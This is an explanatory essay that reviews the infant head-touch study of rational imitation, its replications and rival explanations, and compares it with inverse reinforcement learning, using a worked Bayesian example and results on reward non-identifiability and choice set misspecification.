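# The infant head-touch study as an analogy for learning intent from demonstrations

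## What did the head-touch experiment do, and what did it find?

The head-touch task is an experiment on how infants learn from watching other people. A 14-month-old infant watches an adult light a touch-sensitive lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead, and later gets the lamp to play with. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, reported that infants mostly copied the forehead touch when the adult's hands had been free, but seldom did so when she had been holding a blanket around herself. People usually cite the shorter journal version, published in 2002.

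The study interests people who build robots and AI systems because their machines face the infant's problem. A demonstration shows what someone did, but not which parts of it mattered. A learner that copies everything will also copy accidents and workarounds, while one that goes only for the result may miss the trick that made it work. (One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to work out from behaviour what the demonstrator wanted.)

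Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner reproduces both the demonstrator's particular action and its result, from emulation, in which the learner reproduces the result by whatever action they prefer. Gergely's keynote address to roboticists, *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, credits the distinction to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who used it to separate human children from other apes. On Tomasello's account, a child who sees a new technique copies it, while an ape pursues the outcome by trial and error, using movements it already knows.

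### Meltzoff's puzzle

The head touch came from an earlier experiment, reported in Meltzoff's (1988) *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*. 14-month-olds were shown six actions with six objects, one of them a flat box with a translucent orange panel on top. The experimenter leaned forward from the waist and touched the panel with his forehead three times in 20 seconds, and the panel lit up each time. The infants could only watch. A week later, they had 20 seconds with each object, and 8 of the 12 who had seen the head touch (67%) copied it.

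None of the 24 control infants touched the panel with their heads. Half of them had never seen the box before. The other half had watched the experimenter put his hands on its sides while he lit the panel with a foot switch, so seeing the box light up was not enough to prompt the movement. Meltzoff scored a lean that stopped within about 10 cm of the panel as a head touch, because some infants in bulky overalls had strained towards it in pilot sessions without reaching it.

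Meltzoff took the result to mean that infants remember and copy the means as well as the end. Tomasello agreed, and added that they do so because they identify with the adult. But why would a baby copy this particular means when using a hand is easier and every 14-month-old already knows how to pat things? Meltzoff did not report whether the infants also used their hands. He had also disconnected the panel for the second visit, so nothing they tried would have lit it. The infants who copied the head touch took 3.2 seconds on average to do it. Since the 20-second test began at their first contact with the box, they may well have touched it with a hand first.

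### The principle of rational action

The result was especially awkward for Gergely, whose own earlier work suggested that one-year-olds expect agents to act efficiently. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) had tested this with a cartoon in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. A small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The 12-month-olds watched until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other, it went straight across.

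The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, even though infants generally look longer at what is new. The researchers interpreted the extra looking as surprise, since jumping no longer made sense with the obstacle gone. A control group had watched the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. Those infants looked equally long at both endings, perhaps because an agent that had jumped for no reason gave them no basis for predicting what it would do next.

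Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, turned the expectation into a rule, which they call the principle of rational action. An observer can explain an action by a goal if, and only if, it looks like "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that reality allows. Put more simply, the observer assumes that an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means its situation permits. Csibra and Gergely do not think the infant needs any notion of beliefs or desires for this. She can do it with her own view of the scene: what the circle does, where it ends up and what stands in the way. (The 1995 paper had gone further and credited infants with reading intentions.)

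The rule links an action, a goal and the situational constraints, which are features of the agent's circumstances that make some actions impossible or harder. Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. Gergely describes a version of the cartoon in which a screen hid the ground under the jump. When the screen lifted, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it, so they had apparently inferred one to make sense of the jump. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern, according to *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a thesis that reviews this line of work.

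The psychologist Paul Harris objected that the infants might simply have expected the shortest path. Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues responded by showing infants a rectangle that had to squeeze through a narrow gap in a wall to reach a circle. Later, a wider gap opened further along, which made for a longer trip but required no squeezing. Infants looked longer when the rectangle kept to the short, effortful route, so they seem to consider effort as well as distance.

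The effects in looking-time studies are real but small. Wik pooled 15 papers with 1,020 infants and found a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in the direction the principle predicts, along with signs that journals had favoured positive results. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled a wider set of 76 studies, some about physical objects and some about agents, and found 0.29. One of their checks for missing negative results suggested a problem and another did not. They also found that surprise at unexpected events and interest in new sights depended on different factors (age mattered only for the first), which counts against the suspicion that infants in these studies respond only to visual change. This is decent evidence that infants as a group tend to expect efficient action, but it doesn't show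 that they use this expectation when they decide what to do themselves. The head-touch experiment was an attempt to test whether they do.

### What the experimenters did

Gergely and colleagues noticed that the adult's hands had been free in Meltzoff's demonstration. An infant who expects people to act efficiently might conclude that the adult must have had a reason to use her forehead instead of a hand. If so, infants should not copy the head touch when the adult has an obvious excuse for not using her hands.

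The researchers tested 30 infants aged 14 months, give or take a week. Three did not return for the second visit, which left 27. Each infant sat on the mother's lap about a metre from a table, too far to reach the toys, with the experimenter on the other side. A round touch-sensitive lamp on top of the box replaced Meltzoff's flat panel, because the adult's head and hair had often hidden the panel's light in a pilot.

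The experimenter pretended to be freezing and asked a colleague for a blanket. For 14 infants (the hands-occupied condition), she wrapped it around herself and held it shut with both hands. For the other 13 (the hands-free condition), she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands visible on the table. In both conditions, she then leaned forward and lit the lamp with her forehead three times.

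A week later, the infants returned and were given the lamp. Two observers, who did not know which demonstration an infant had seen, scored the first 20 seconds from video. They followed Meltzoff's rule and counted any time an infant's head came within 10 cm of the lamp as an attempt to imitate. They also counted hand touches and the times an infant pointed at the adult. Their scores agreed 97% of the time.

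### The counts

| Condition | Infants | Copied the head touch | Used only a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 13 | 9 (69%) | 4 |
| Hands occupied | 14 | 3 (21%) | 11 |

These figures come from the 2002 version, and Gergely charts the same counts in the keynote. The 2001 conference paper prints 75% and 27% instead, which looks like a mistake. Its text mentions 12 imitators in all and 11 non-imitators among the 14 infants in the hands-occupied group, which again gives 3 imitators in that group and 9 in the other. Its chi-square statistic of 6.238 also exactly matches 9 of 13 against 3 of 14. The printed percentages would fit groups of 12 and 11 infants, but the paper lists groups of 13 and 14.

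A gap of 48 percentage points is large, but it comes from 27 babies. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than chi-square, gives a two-sided p of about 0.02, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 10 to 70 points. If one infant had been scored differently, so that the hands-free group had 8 imitators or the hands-occupied group had 4, p would be above 0.05. Such a change is easy to imagine, because the scoring depended on whether a leaning baby got within 10 cm.

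Infants in the hands-occupied group may have copied the adult less often because they forgot what she did, but there was some evidence against this. Of the 11 infants in that group who did not copy her, six pointed at her during the test, often smiling or giggling, as if they remembered her funny trick. The other five gave no such sign, and pointing at a person is a loose measure of what a baby remembers.

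### Two judgements

Gergely and colleagues called their explanation rational imitation, meaning that infants copy an unusual action only if they judge it a sensible means for someone in their own situation. Infants judge whether the action was sensible for the demonstrator while they watch, then whether it is sensible for themselves before they act.

When the adult was holding the blanket shut, she had no free hand, so using her head made sense. The infant has both hands free, so she uses one of them instead of her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, her situation matched the infant's, so whatever made the head touch worthwhile for her should make it worthwhile for the infant too.

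Infants in the hands-occupied condition can see why the demonstrator used her head, but those in the hands-free condition have to assume that she had a reason. The cartoon studies give mixed support for this step. In the 1995 study, infants who had watched the circle jump needlessly seemed to stop predicting what it would do, and across the 17 similar control conditions that Wik pooled, infants showed no preference either way. Gergely points instead to the control group of the squeezing study. Those infants had watched the rectangle squeeze through a narrow gap even though an easier detour was always open, and they then seemed to expect more squeezing. They may have assumed a reason they couldn't see or, as Gergely allows, just taken it for the kind of rectangle that squeezes. If needless effort can lead infants either to stop predicting or to assume a hidden reason, a theory needs a way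 to predict which will happen, and the principle of rational action does not provide one by itself.

### Every infant also used a hand

All 27 infants, including every infant who copied the head touch, touched the lamp with a hand within the 20 seconds, about twice each on average. The authors had not expected this. Of the 12 who copied, 9 used a hand first and lit the lamp with it before using their head. Gergely says in the keynote that the hand always came first, which does not fit 9 out of 12. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) also saw every infant use a hand in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They found a similar gap between the two conditions but reject the rational explanation for it.

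This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. An infant who had concluded that the forehead was the better tool should have started with it. Most of the imitators used their hands first, saw that this worked, and then used their heads anyway. The experiment therefore measured whether infants added a head touch, which is a weaker criterion than whether they chose the head over the hand.

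Gergely and colleagues offered two explanations for the infants' head touch. It might have been a message to the adult, who was sitting across the table again, that the infant remembered what she had done and wanted her to do it again. Or it might have been an investigation, in which the infant still assumes the adult had some reason to prefer her forehead, can't see what it was, and tries the movement to find out what it offers that a hand does not. Gergely favoured this second explanation in the keynote, where he attributed the behaviour to "epistemic hunger". It would explain why infants used a hand first, since they would need something to compare the head touch with. It would also explain why most infants in the hands-occupied group didn't try the head touch, since they could already see that the adult used her head because the blanket kept her hands busy. The counts don't show which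 explanation is right, though, and in 2001 Gergely and colleagues said they were still running the studies meant to settle this.

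## Were the infants reasoning about the adult's choice?

In most repeats of the head-touch experiment by other laboratories, infants copied more when the adult's hands were free, but researchers disagree about why. Two rival explanations involve no reasoning about the adult's choice. On the distraction account, the odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket draws the infant's attention away from what she does with her head. On the motor resonance account, infants copy an action when its posture matches movements they can make themselves. Gergely and his colleagues have also changed their explanation because they came to think nothing the infants did could have counted against the first version.

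### Does the result hold up?

Beisert and colleagues, who proposed the distraction account, first repeated the original experiment. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch in the hands-free condition, compared with 4 of 14 in the hands-occupied condition. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely found that 11 of 17 infants copied it when the adult's hands were free, compared with 4 of 17 when they were occupied. The infants in that study waited ten minutes instead of a week to get the lamp.

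In *Fourteen-Month-Olds Adapt Their Imitative Behavior in Light of a Model's Constraints*, Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) tested whether the same infant would copy in one condition and not in the other. They showed 82 infants two odd actions, pressing a box with the forehead and sitting down on one. The adult's hands were free during one action and holding something during the other. The infants copied on about 19% of hands-free trials and 8% of hands-occupied trials. This difference came from infants whose first box lit up. Those whose first box played a tune copied about equally often in both conditions, perhaps because they were busy exploring the box to find the sound.

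When an infant's first trial used the classic set-up of a lamp touched with the forehead, 4 of 9 infants copied the action in one condition and none of 13 did in the other. When the first trial used one of the other boxes and actions, only 3 of 28 and 1 of 25 copied, which is too few to show whether the effect extends beyond the lamp.

Two other studies found no difference between the hands-free and hands-occupied conditions. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 30 infants in a laboratory (average age 16.6 months) and 33 at home or in day care (13.3 months). In each condition, 46% copied the head touch. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, did not reproduce the effect with 34 infants.

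| Study | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, original procedure | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Gellén and Buttelmann, lamp task on the first trial | 4 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

Adding up the rows gives 58% against 29%. This is a crude sum and not a meta-analysis, since the waiting period and the time infants had to respond varied between studies. It suggests that the effect is real but probably smaller than in the original experiment.

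Heimann and colleagues may have found no effect because of their procedure. Their experimenters put on the blanket without shivering or saying they were cold, so the infants may not have seen it as a reason for not using the hands. But the null result is also hard for the rival accounts to explain. The blanket covered the adult's hands and torso, which should have been just as distracting, and it kept her hands off the table, which should have disrupted the match in posture. The sample was also small, so the result is compatible with a gap of up to about 25 points in either direction.

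### Did the blanket distract them?

If the blanket distracts infants because it is strange, it should stop distracting them once they are used to it. Beisert and colleagues tested this with a third group of infants. The adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant without using her hands. She kicked a ball around, then relied on the parent's help at the table. When she later lit the lamp with her forehead, still holding the blanket, 11 of 15 infants copied her.

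Rational imitation predicts the opposite. The infants had watched an adult with no free hands for several minutes, so they had an even better explanation for the head touch than infants in the ordinary hands-occupied condition. A defender could reply that an adult who kicks a ball for five minutes rather than let go of a blanket seems to prefer not to use her hands. That would make the head touch a choice again, but this explanation is made to fit the result.

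The fourth group tested the opposite prediction. The adult's hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table beside the lamp. Eight of 15 infants copied the head touch, compared with 10 of 14 without the smileys. The drop was not significant. The paper gives p = 0.18, but its counts give 0.32. It seems to have swapped this p-value with the one for the comparison with the hands-occupied group. Beisert and colleagues also report a significant trend across the hands-free, smiley and hands-occupied groups, in that order. However, the hands-free and hands-occupied groups already differed, so the trend is weak evidence that the smileys had an effect.

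The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), said copying in the smiley condition had "dropped considerably" and quoted one of the researchers as saying that rational thinking "can be ruled out". The familiar-blanket result is a serious problem for rational imitation, but it comes from 15 infants, and the other half of the argument didn't work.

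The distraction account also predicts that infants will watch the head action less when the adult is holding the blanket. Buttelmann and colleagues tracked the eyes of their 34 infants, and of 31 adults, during the demonstration. Both groups mostly watched the head action, and did so about as much when the adult was holding the blanket as when her hands were free. This would be good evidence against distraction if the infants had then copied less in the hands-occupied condition. They didn't, so a supporter of the distraction account can say that these infants weren't distracted and therefore had no reason to copy less.

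Gellén and Buttelmann could also check for distraction because their infants saw each demonstration twice, and a blanket should be less distracting the second time. In the hands-occupied condition, copying did not rise reliably on the second trial over the first 20 seconds of the response period, which counts against distraction. It did rise reliably over the whole response period, as distraction predicts. But copying also rose in the hands-free condition, where distraction predicts no change, so infants may simply copy more when an adult repeats a demonstration.

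### Did the adult's posture matter?

When infants try the head touch, they generally put their hands on the table to steady themselves. Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Harold Bekkering from the original study, based the motor resonance account on this observation. They argue that seeing an action activates the infant's own motor programme for it, if the infant has one. An adult with her hands on the table performs the head touch as a baby would, whereas a 14-month-old can't make the same movement as an adult clutching a blanket without toppling forward.

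The 2011 paper *Imitation in infancy: Rational or motor resonance?* added three conditions that separate the position of the adult's hands from whether the adult could have used them. Heimann and colleagues describe the conditions and the outcome.

| Condition | Where the adult's hands were | Rational imitation predicts | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | On the table | High | High |
| Balls | On the table, holding a ball each | Low | High |
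| Hands up | In the air | High | Low |
| Button | Free under a blanket fastened by a large button | High | Low |
| Hands occupied | Under the blanket, holding it | Low | Low |

Copying followed the position of the hands in every row. The balls and hands-up results are the hardest to explain by rational imitation, because the infants could see the adult's hands and whether they were busy. The button condition is less clear. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) point out in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that infants may not know what a button does, and that an adult with her hands under a blanket looks much the same whether or not she is holding the blanket. The adult had shown beforehand that her hands were free, for instance by rearranging her chair, but infants may not connect that with what she did next.

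Buttelmann and Zmyj were responding to a companion paper by the same group, which used the button in two further conditions. In one, the adult touched the lamp with her hand, which had no effect, and then lit it with her head. Infants still copied the head touch less than in the hands-free condition, although they had just seen a hand fail. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that the lamp was off when the infants got it, so they may have tried a hand, concluded that it was broken and given up. That is plausible. Their other reply, that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here, is less convincing, because an infant who has seen a hand fail and a head succeed has good reason to copy the head touch.

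Distraction can also explain the tabulated results. Beisert and colleagues argue that raised arms and a buttoned-up blanket are odd enough to distract infants, while the balls were no longer distracting because the adult had finished playing with them before she bent down. Their familiar-blanket condition is also a problem for motor resonance, because 11 of 15 infants copied the adult even though her hands were nowhere near the table.

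On the other hand, Heimann and colleagues describe a later experiment by Paulus's group in which the difference between the conditions disappeared when infants could reach the lamp with their heads without leaning on their hands. Motor resonance predicts this, because an infant who doesn't need her hands for support can match either posture. The distraction and rational imitation accounts don't predict it, because moving the lamp changes neither how strange the adult looks nor whether she had a choice. So the distraction and motor resonance accounts each explain a result that the other has difficulty explaining, and neither has replaced the other.

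### What would the reasoning require?

*Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* (Paulus, 2012) argues that there is reason to doubt rational imitation even without the head-touch data. To judge that the adult could have used her hands, an infant has to know what another person is able to do, relate that person's body to her own, and consider an action that didn't happen. Paulus argues that one-year-olds can do none of these. In a study he ran with Chris Moore, children had to choose who could help with a task, such as a tall or a short person to fetch something from a high cupboard. Two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble with this, and only five-year-olds could justify their choice using what they knew about people's abilities.

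This argument depends on how difficult the reasoning has to be. Picking a helper and defending the choice is much harder than noticing that someone's hands are full. The looking-time studies suggest that infants take account of obstacles long before they could pass such a test, and the principle of rational action doesn't require them to think about minds. But even this simpler reasoning requires the infant to compare what the adult did with something else she could have done.

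There is some evidence that the ability appears around the first birthday. Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009), in *The development of rational imitation in 9- and 12-month-old infants*, showed infants videos of a person lighting a lamp with the head while the hands were free, holding a blanket or physically restrained. According to Heimann and colleagues, the 12-month-olds copied selectively only when the person's hands were tied to the table. The 9-month-olds did not copy selectively at all. The tied hands are interesting because they were still at the table, where motor resonance says they should encourage copying. But a person tied to a table is also quite a distracting sight. (Norbert Zmyj, who led this study, later co-wrote both the distraction paper and the commentary against motor resonance.)

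Animals show a similar pattern. In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) reviews a study he co-wrote in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with her paw instead of her mouth. They copied the paw action when her mouth had been empty, but used their mouths when she had been carrying a ball. Gellén and Buttelmann report that chimpanzees raised among humans copied odd actions on 37.5% of trials when the demonstrator's hands were free and 18.8% when they were occupied. Yet in other experiments that Paulus cites, chimpanzees couldn't tell which of two people was physically able to pass them food. Huber leaves open whether the dogs considered the demonstrator's mind or only the action, the goal and the obstacle. Beisert and colleagues take the animal results as a hint that something simpler than reasoning explains the pattern in all these species.

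### From efficiency to teaching

Király, Csibra and Gergely raise a different objection, this time to their own earlier theory. Efficiency alone can't explain why infants copy the head touch when the adult's hands are free, so the earlier theory supposed that infants were looking for a hidden reason for the adult's choice. But then infants would be applying the principle of rational action whether or not they copied, and no result could show that they weren't.

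Their revised theory adds a role for communication. In the original experiment, the adult called the infant's name, made eye contact and then performed the action for her. Király and colleagues argue that infants treat this kind of demonstration as a lesson and expect it to contain something new and relevant that they couldn't easily work out alone. When the object is unfamiliar, infants expect to learn what it does and how people are supposed to use it. Many human customs, such as eating with cutlery, look inefficient to a newcomer, so a learner who rejected every action that seemed inefficient would fail to learn many of them.

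Efficiency still determines which parts of the demonstration the infant learns. When the adult's hands are occupied by the blanket, the infant learns only that touching the lamp lights it up, because the blanket explains why the adult used her head. When the adult's hands are free, using her head is an inefficient way to touch the lamp, so the infant learns two sub-goals: touching the lamp and touching it with the head. Infants later pursue both, which would explain why they use their hands as well as their heads.

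If this is right, the gap between the conditions should disappear when nobody is teaching. Király and colleagues tested 69 infants aged 14 months. Half saw the usual demonstration. The others were playing with a parent about two metres away when a stranger walked in, sounded a buzzer to get their attention and lit the lamp with her forehead, without looking at or speaking to them. A colleague behind a one-way mirror used a hidden light to signal when the infant was watching.

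| Demonstration | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Incidental | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The gap did disappear, and the difference between the two patterns was significant (p = 0.012). This counts against both rival accounts, because the blanket was just as odd and the adult's hands were in the same places whether or not she spoke to the infant. Infants in all four groups also spent similar amounts of time watching her, although that measure doesn't separate looking at her head from looking at the blanket.

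The counts don't fully support the revised theory's claim that infants copied arbitrary actions only after a communicative demonstration. In the incidental groups, 13 of the 35 infants copied the head touch, compared with 15 of 34 in the communicative groups. Meltzoff's control infants never used their heads, so it's unlikely that all 13 did it by chance. Teaching seems to have had more effect on which infants copied than on how many did. Part of the significant result comes from a rise in copying in the hands-occupied condition, which the theory doesn't predict. The theory does predict the drop in the hands-free condition, from 11 infants in the communicative group to 5 in the incidental group, but that drop has a p of about 0.08 when tested alone.

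The way infants copied gives the theory better support. Of the 28 who made a head touch, only three began with the forehead. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, while eight got close without touching. An infant whose motor system was echoing the adult's movement should have been more accurate. The variety looks more like infants trying to bring head and lamp together however they could, although babies also put their mouths on things for other reasons.

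A second experiment showed that teaching isn't enough by itself. When the adult went through the communicative routine but stopped about 2 cm short of the lamp, so it never lit up, only 1 of 14 infants copied her. Paulus's group had found the same with a lamp that was switched off. They attribute the lack of copying to a missing link between a movement and its effect, while Király and colleagues attribute it to a missing goal.

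The experiment also tested the earlier idea that the head touch is a message to the adult. A week after a hands-free demonstration, 9 of 13 infants copied the head touch with the adult sitting opposite them, and 9 of 18 copied it with only their parent in the room. The difference was not significant, though with so few infants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the adult's presence. But half the infants in the second group touched the lamp with their heads without the adult there, so the head touch can't always have been a message to her.

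## How does the infants' supposed inference become a method for learning goals?

Gergely himself brought the head-touch study to robotics in a 2003 keynote at a conference on epigenetic robotics, a field that tries to build robots that develop as children do. He had never built a robot, so he started from a question that the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati had asked the year before: "How does a robot know what to imitate?" They had complained that robots of the time copied any person in view without understanding what the person was trying to do.

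Many roboticists were then working on the correspondence problem, which is how to turn an observed movement into motor commands for the robot's own body. Gergely argued that solving this would not be enough, because a robot that can copy any movement still has to choose which ones to copy. He compared a robot that can't choose to patients with frontal lobe damage who can't stop themselves repeating an examiner's gestures. Healthy children copy more selectively. When Bekkering and colleagues asked three- to six-year-olds to copy an adult who reached across his body to touch his ear, the children almost always touched the correct ear, but very often used the hand on that side instead of reaching across.

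Gergely advised giving robots explicit representations of goals, constraints and efficiency, and letting them use these to decide when to imitate and when to emulate. He doubted that a neural network without such concepts could do the same, though he called this an empirical question. He did not propose an algorithm, and the keynote doesn't mention the candidate that computer scientists already had.

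### Copying actions and inferring goals

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a system to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. In the early 1990s, a student, Dean Pomerleau, used it to teach a small neural network to steer a military vehicle along the highway from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie. The writer Brian Christian tells this story in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's (2021) *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, and explains the method's main weakness. A small steering error leaves the car at an angle the human driver never got into, so the network has no example to follow and its next error is likely to be worse.

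Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Once the learner has a reward function, it can make its own plan, which can differ from the demonstrator's if its body or circumstances are different. Goals are also often simpler than the behaviour they produce. For example, a driver mostly wants to keep moving and avoid hitting anything, but how she steers depends on the cars around her.

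Suppose a robot with free hands watches the adult in the blanket light the lamp with her head. Behavioral cloning would train the robot to copy her action and use its own head. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot could infer that she wanted the lamp lit and use its hand.

However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

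Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, kept all the candidate goals and gave each a probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. It comes from a model of planning in which every action takes some effort and the agent usually, but not always, takes the route to its goal that requires the least. The second term is how plausible the goal was beforehand. Baker and colleagues based their model on the 1995 cartoon study and its successors, so it is close to a numerical version of the principle of rational action. Like that principle, it leaves out the agent's beliefs.

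They tested the model on 16 adults, who watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. In some mazes, the dot went around a solid wall, and people thought goals A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot ignored the gap, people rated B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through. The gap matters for the same reason that free hands matter in the head-touch task. An agent's choice of a harder action is informative only if an easier one was available. In the model that best predicted the ratings, the dot's goal could change along the way. The results are good evidence about adults, who had been told that the dots were aliens pursuing goals, but they don't show whether infants make the same inference.

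Baker and colleagues cite the head-touch study as one of several showing that infants' interpretations of behaviour broadly fit inverse planning. IRL is older than the study, so the study can't be its source and is better seen as a parallel. The study also doesn't seem to be a standard reference in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Christian introduces IRL in the interview with a different finding, that toddlers of about 18 months will open a cabinet for an adult whose hands are full. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which treats demonstrations as the work of a planner with limited powers, cites research on whether infants copy accidents as well as intended actions.

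### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Touching the lamp with a hand lowers a person's utility by 1, and touching it with the head lowers it by 3. The learner thinks there is a 10% chance that using the head has a hidden benefit that adds 4. It also assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(utility), so they usually, but not always, pick the better option.

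If the benefit is real, the head touch is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and the hand touch −1, and an adult with free hands will use her head 88% of the time. If there is no benefit, the head touch is worth −3, and she will use it 12% of the time. A head touch is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the benefit is real as if it is not. Seeing one raises the learner's odds that the benefit is real from 1:9 to 7.4:9, a probability of 0.45. Three independent head touches each multiply the odds by 7.4, which raises the probability to 0.98.

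When the adult's hands are occupied, she can only light the lamp with her head. If she lights it at all, she will use her head whether or not there is a benefit, so the learner's estimate stays at 0.1 however often she does it.

The learner, whose own hands are free, must then choose between using its head and using a hand. If p is the probability it assigns to the benefit being real, the head touch is worth 4p − 3 on average. Using a hand is worth −1, so the head touch is better only if p is above 0.5.

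| What the learner saw | Probability of a hidden benefit | Better action for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | Hand |
| Hands free, one head touch | 0.45 | Hand |
| Hands free, three independent head touches | 0.98 | Head |
| Hands occupied, any number of head touches | 0.10 | Hand |
| Hands occupied, three head touches, but the learner missed the blanket | 0.98 | Hand, but it uses its head |

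This reproduces the pattern that Gergely and colleagues reported, but only if the three touches count as separate choices. An adult who touches a lamp three times in a row has probably made one choice. Counting the touches that way would leave the learner at 0.45, just below the threshold for touching the lamp with its head.

It could still be worth trying the head once if that one try would reveal whether the benefit exists. If the probability of a benefit is 0.45, the try is worthwhile as long as the learner expects to light the lamp even once more. At 0.1, the learner would need to expect more than eight further uses. This is one way to make sense of Gergely's "epistemic hunger", and it allows for infants who use a hand first and then try the head as well.

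The last row of the table shows how the method fails. A learner that overlooks the blanket does the same arithmetic as before, becomes almost certain that using the head has a benefit when it probably doesn't, and copies the head touch for that reason. A cloned policy would make the same movement without forming this belief. The belief could also affect what the learner does with other lamps.

### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

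The example assumes that the adult chooses fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't infer this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, plus a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Someone who lights a lamp may want it lit and be good at getting what she wants. She may also want nothing and light it anyway, or want it dark and reliably act against her own wants. All three descriptions can predict the same actions in every situation, so more observation doesn't help the learner choose between them.

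Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Describing the person who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong takes hardly any more code than describing the sensible person. The explanation that the person wants nothing is among the simplest, and a realistic account of human wants and biases is probably much more complicated.

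They respond to their own result by saying that the learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The principle of rational action is a good candidate. Before the learner has seen the woman do anything, the principle rules out the possibility that she always defeats her own purposes.

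Some evidence suggests that infants don't have to learn this assumption from their own actions. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants* (Skerry, Carey and Spelke, 2013), three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro-covered toys. They then watched an adult reach over a barrier for an object. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if she still reached in an arc than if she reached straight. Infants who had worn mittens without Velcro, or had no training, showed no such difference. The training involved no barriers, so it couldn't have taught the infants that people adjust their reach to obstacles. Skerry and colleagues suggest that the training helped the infants recognize the adult's goal, and that they already expected her to pursue it efficiently. The evidence is only suggestive,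 since each group had 20 infants.

The principle gives a learner a starting point, but people violate it in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A model with random errors, like the one in the worked example, can account for an occasional slip but not a habit. If the adult uses her head on three separate occasions because she always has, the learner will again reach 0.98.

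*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still produces a well-defined reward function when the model is wrong, but that it may not be the one the person actually has. Getting a well-defined reward function therefore doesn't show that the model of behaviour was right.

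Even with a correct model of behaviour, several reward functions may fit the evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that most existing methods pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were true. The paper proposes choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest, and measuring that loss to see whether the learner knows enough to act.

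This is safer but can be very cautious. In the lamp example, a blanket demonstration fits both "benefit" and "no benefit", and guessing wrong means a loss of 2 either way. A learner that only minimizes its worst-case loss would choose between hand and head by coin toss, which cuts its expected loss to 1 in both cases. A learner that also took the 10% prior into account would use its hand. Lazzati and Metelli designed their approach for cases where no such prior is available, so the comparison mostly shows how much the prior affects the choice.

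### What if the learner misses a constraint?

The missed blanket is an example of choice set misspecification, in which the robot is wrong about what the human could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

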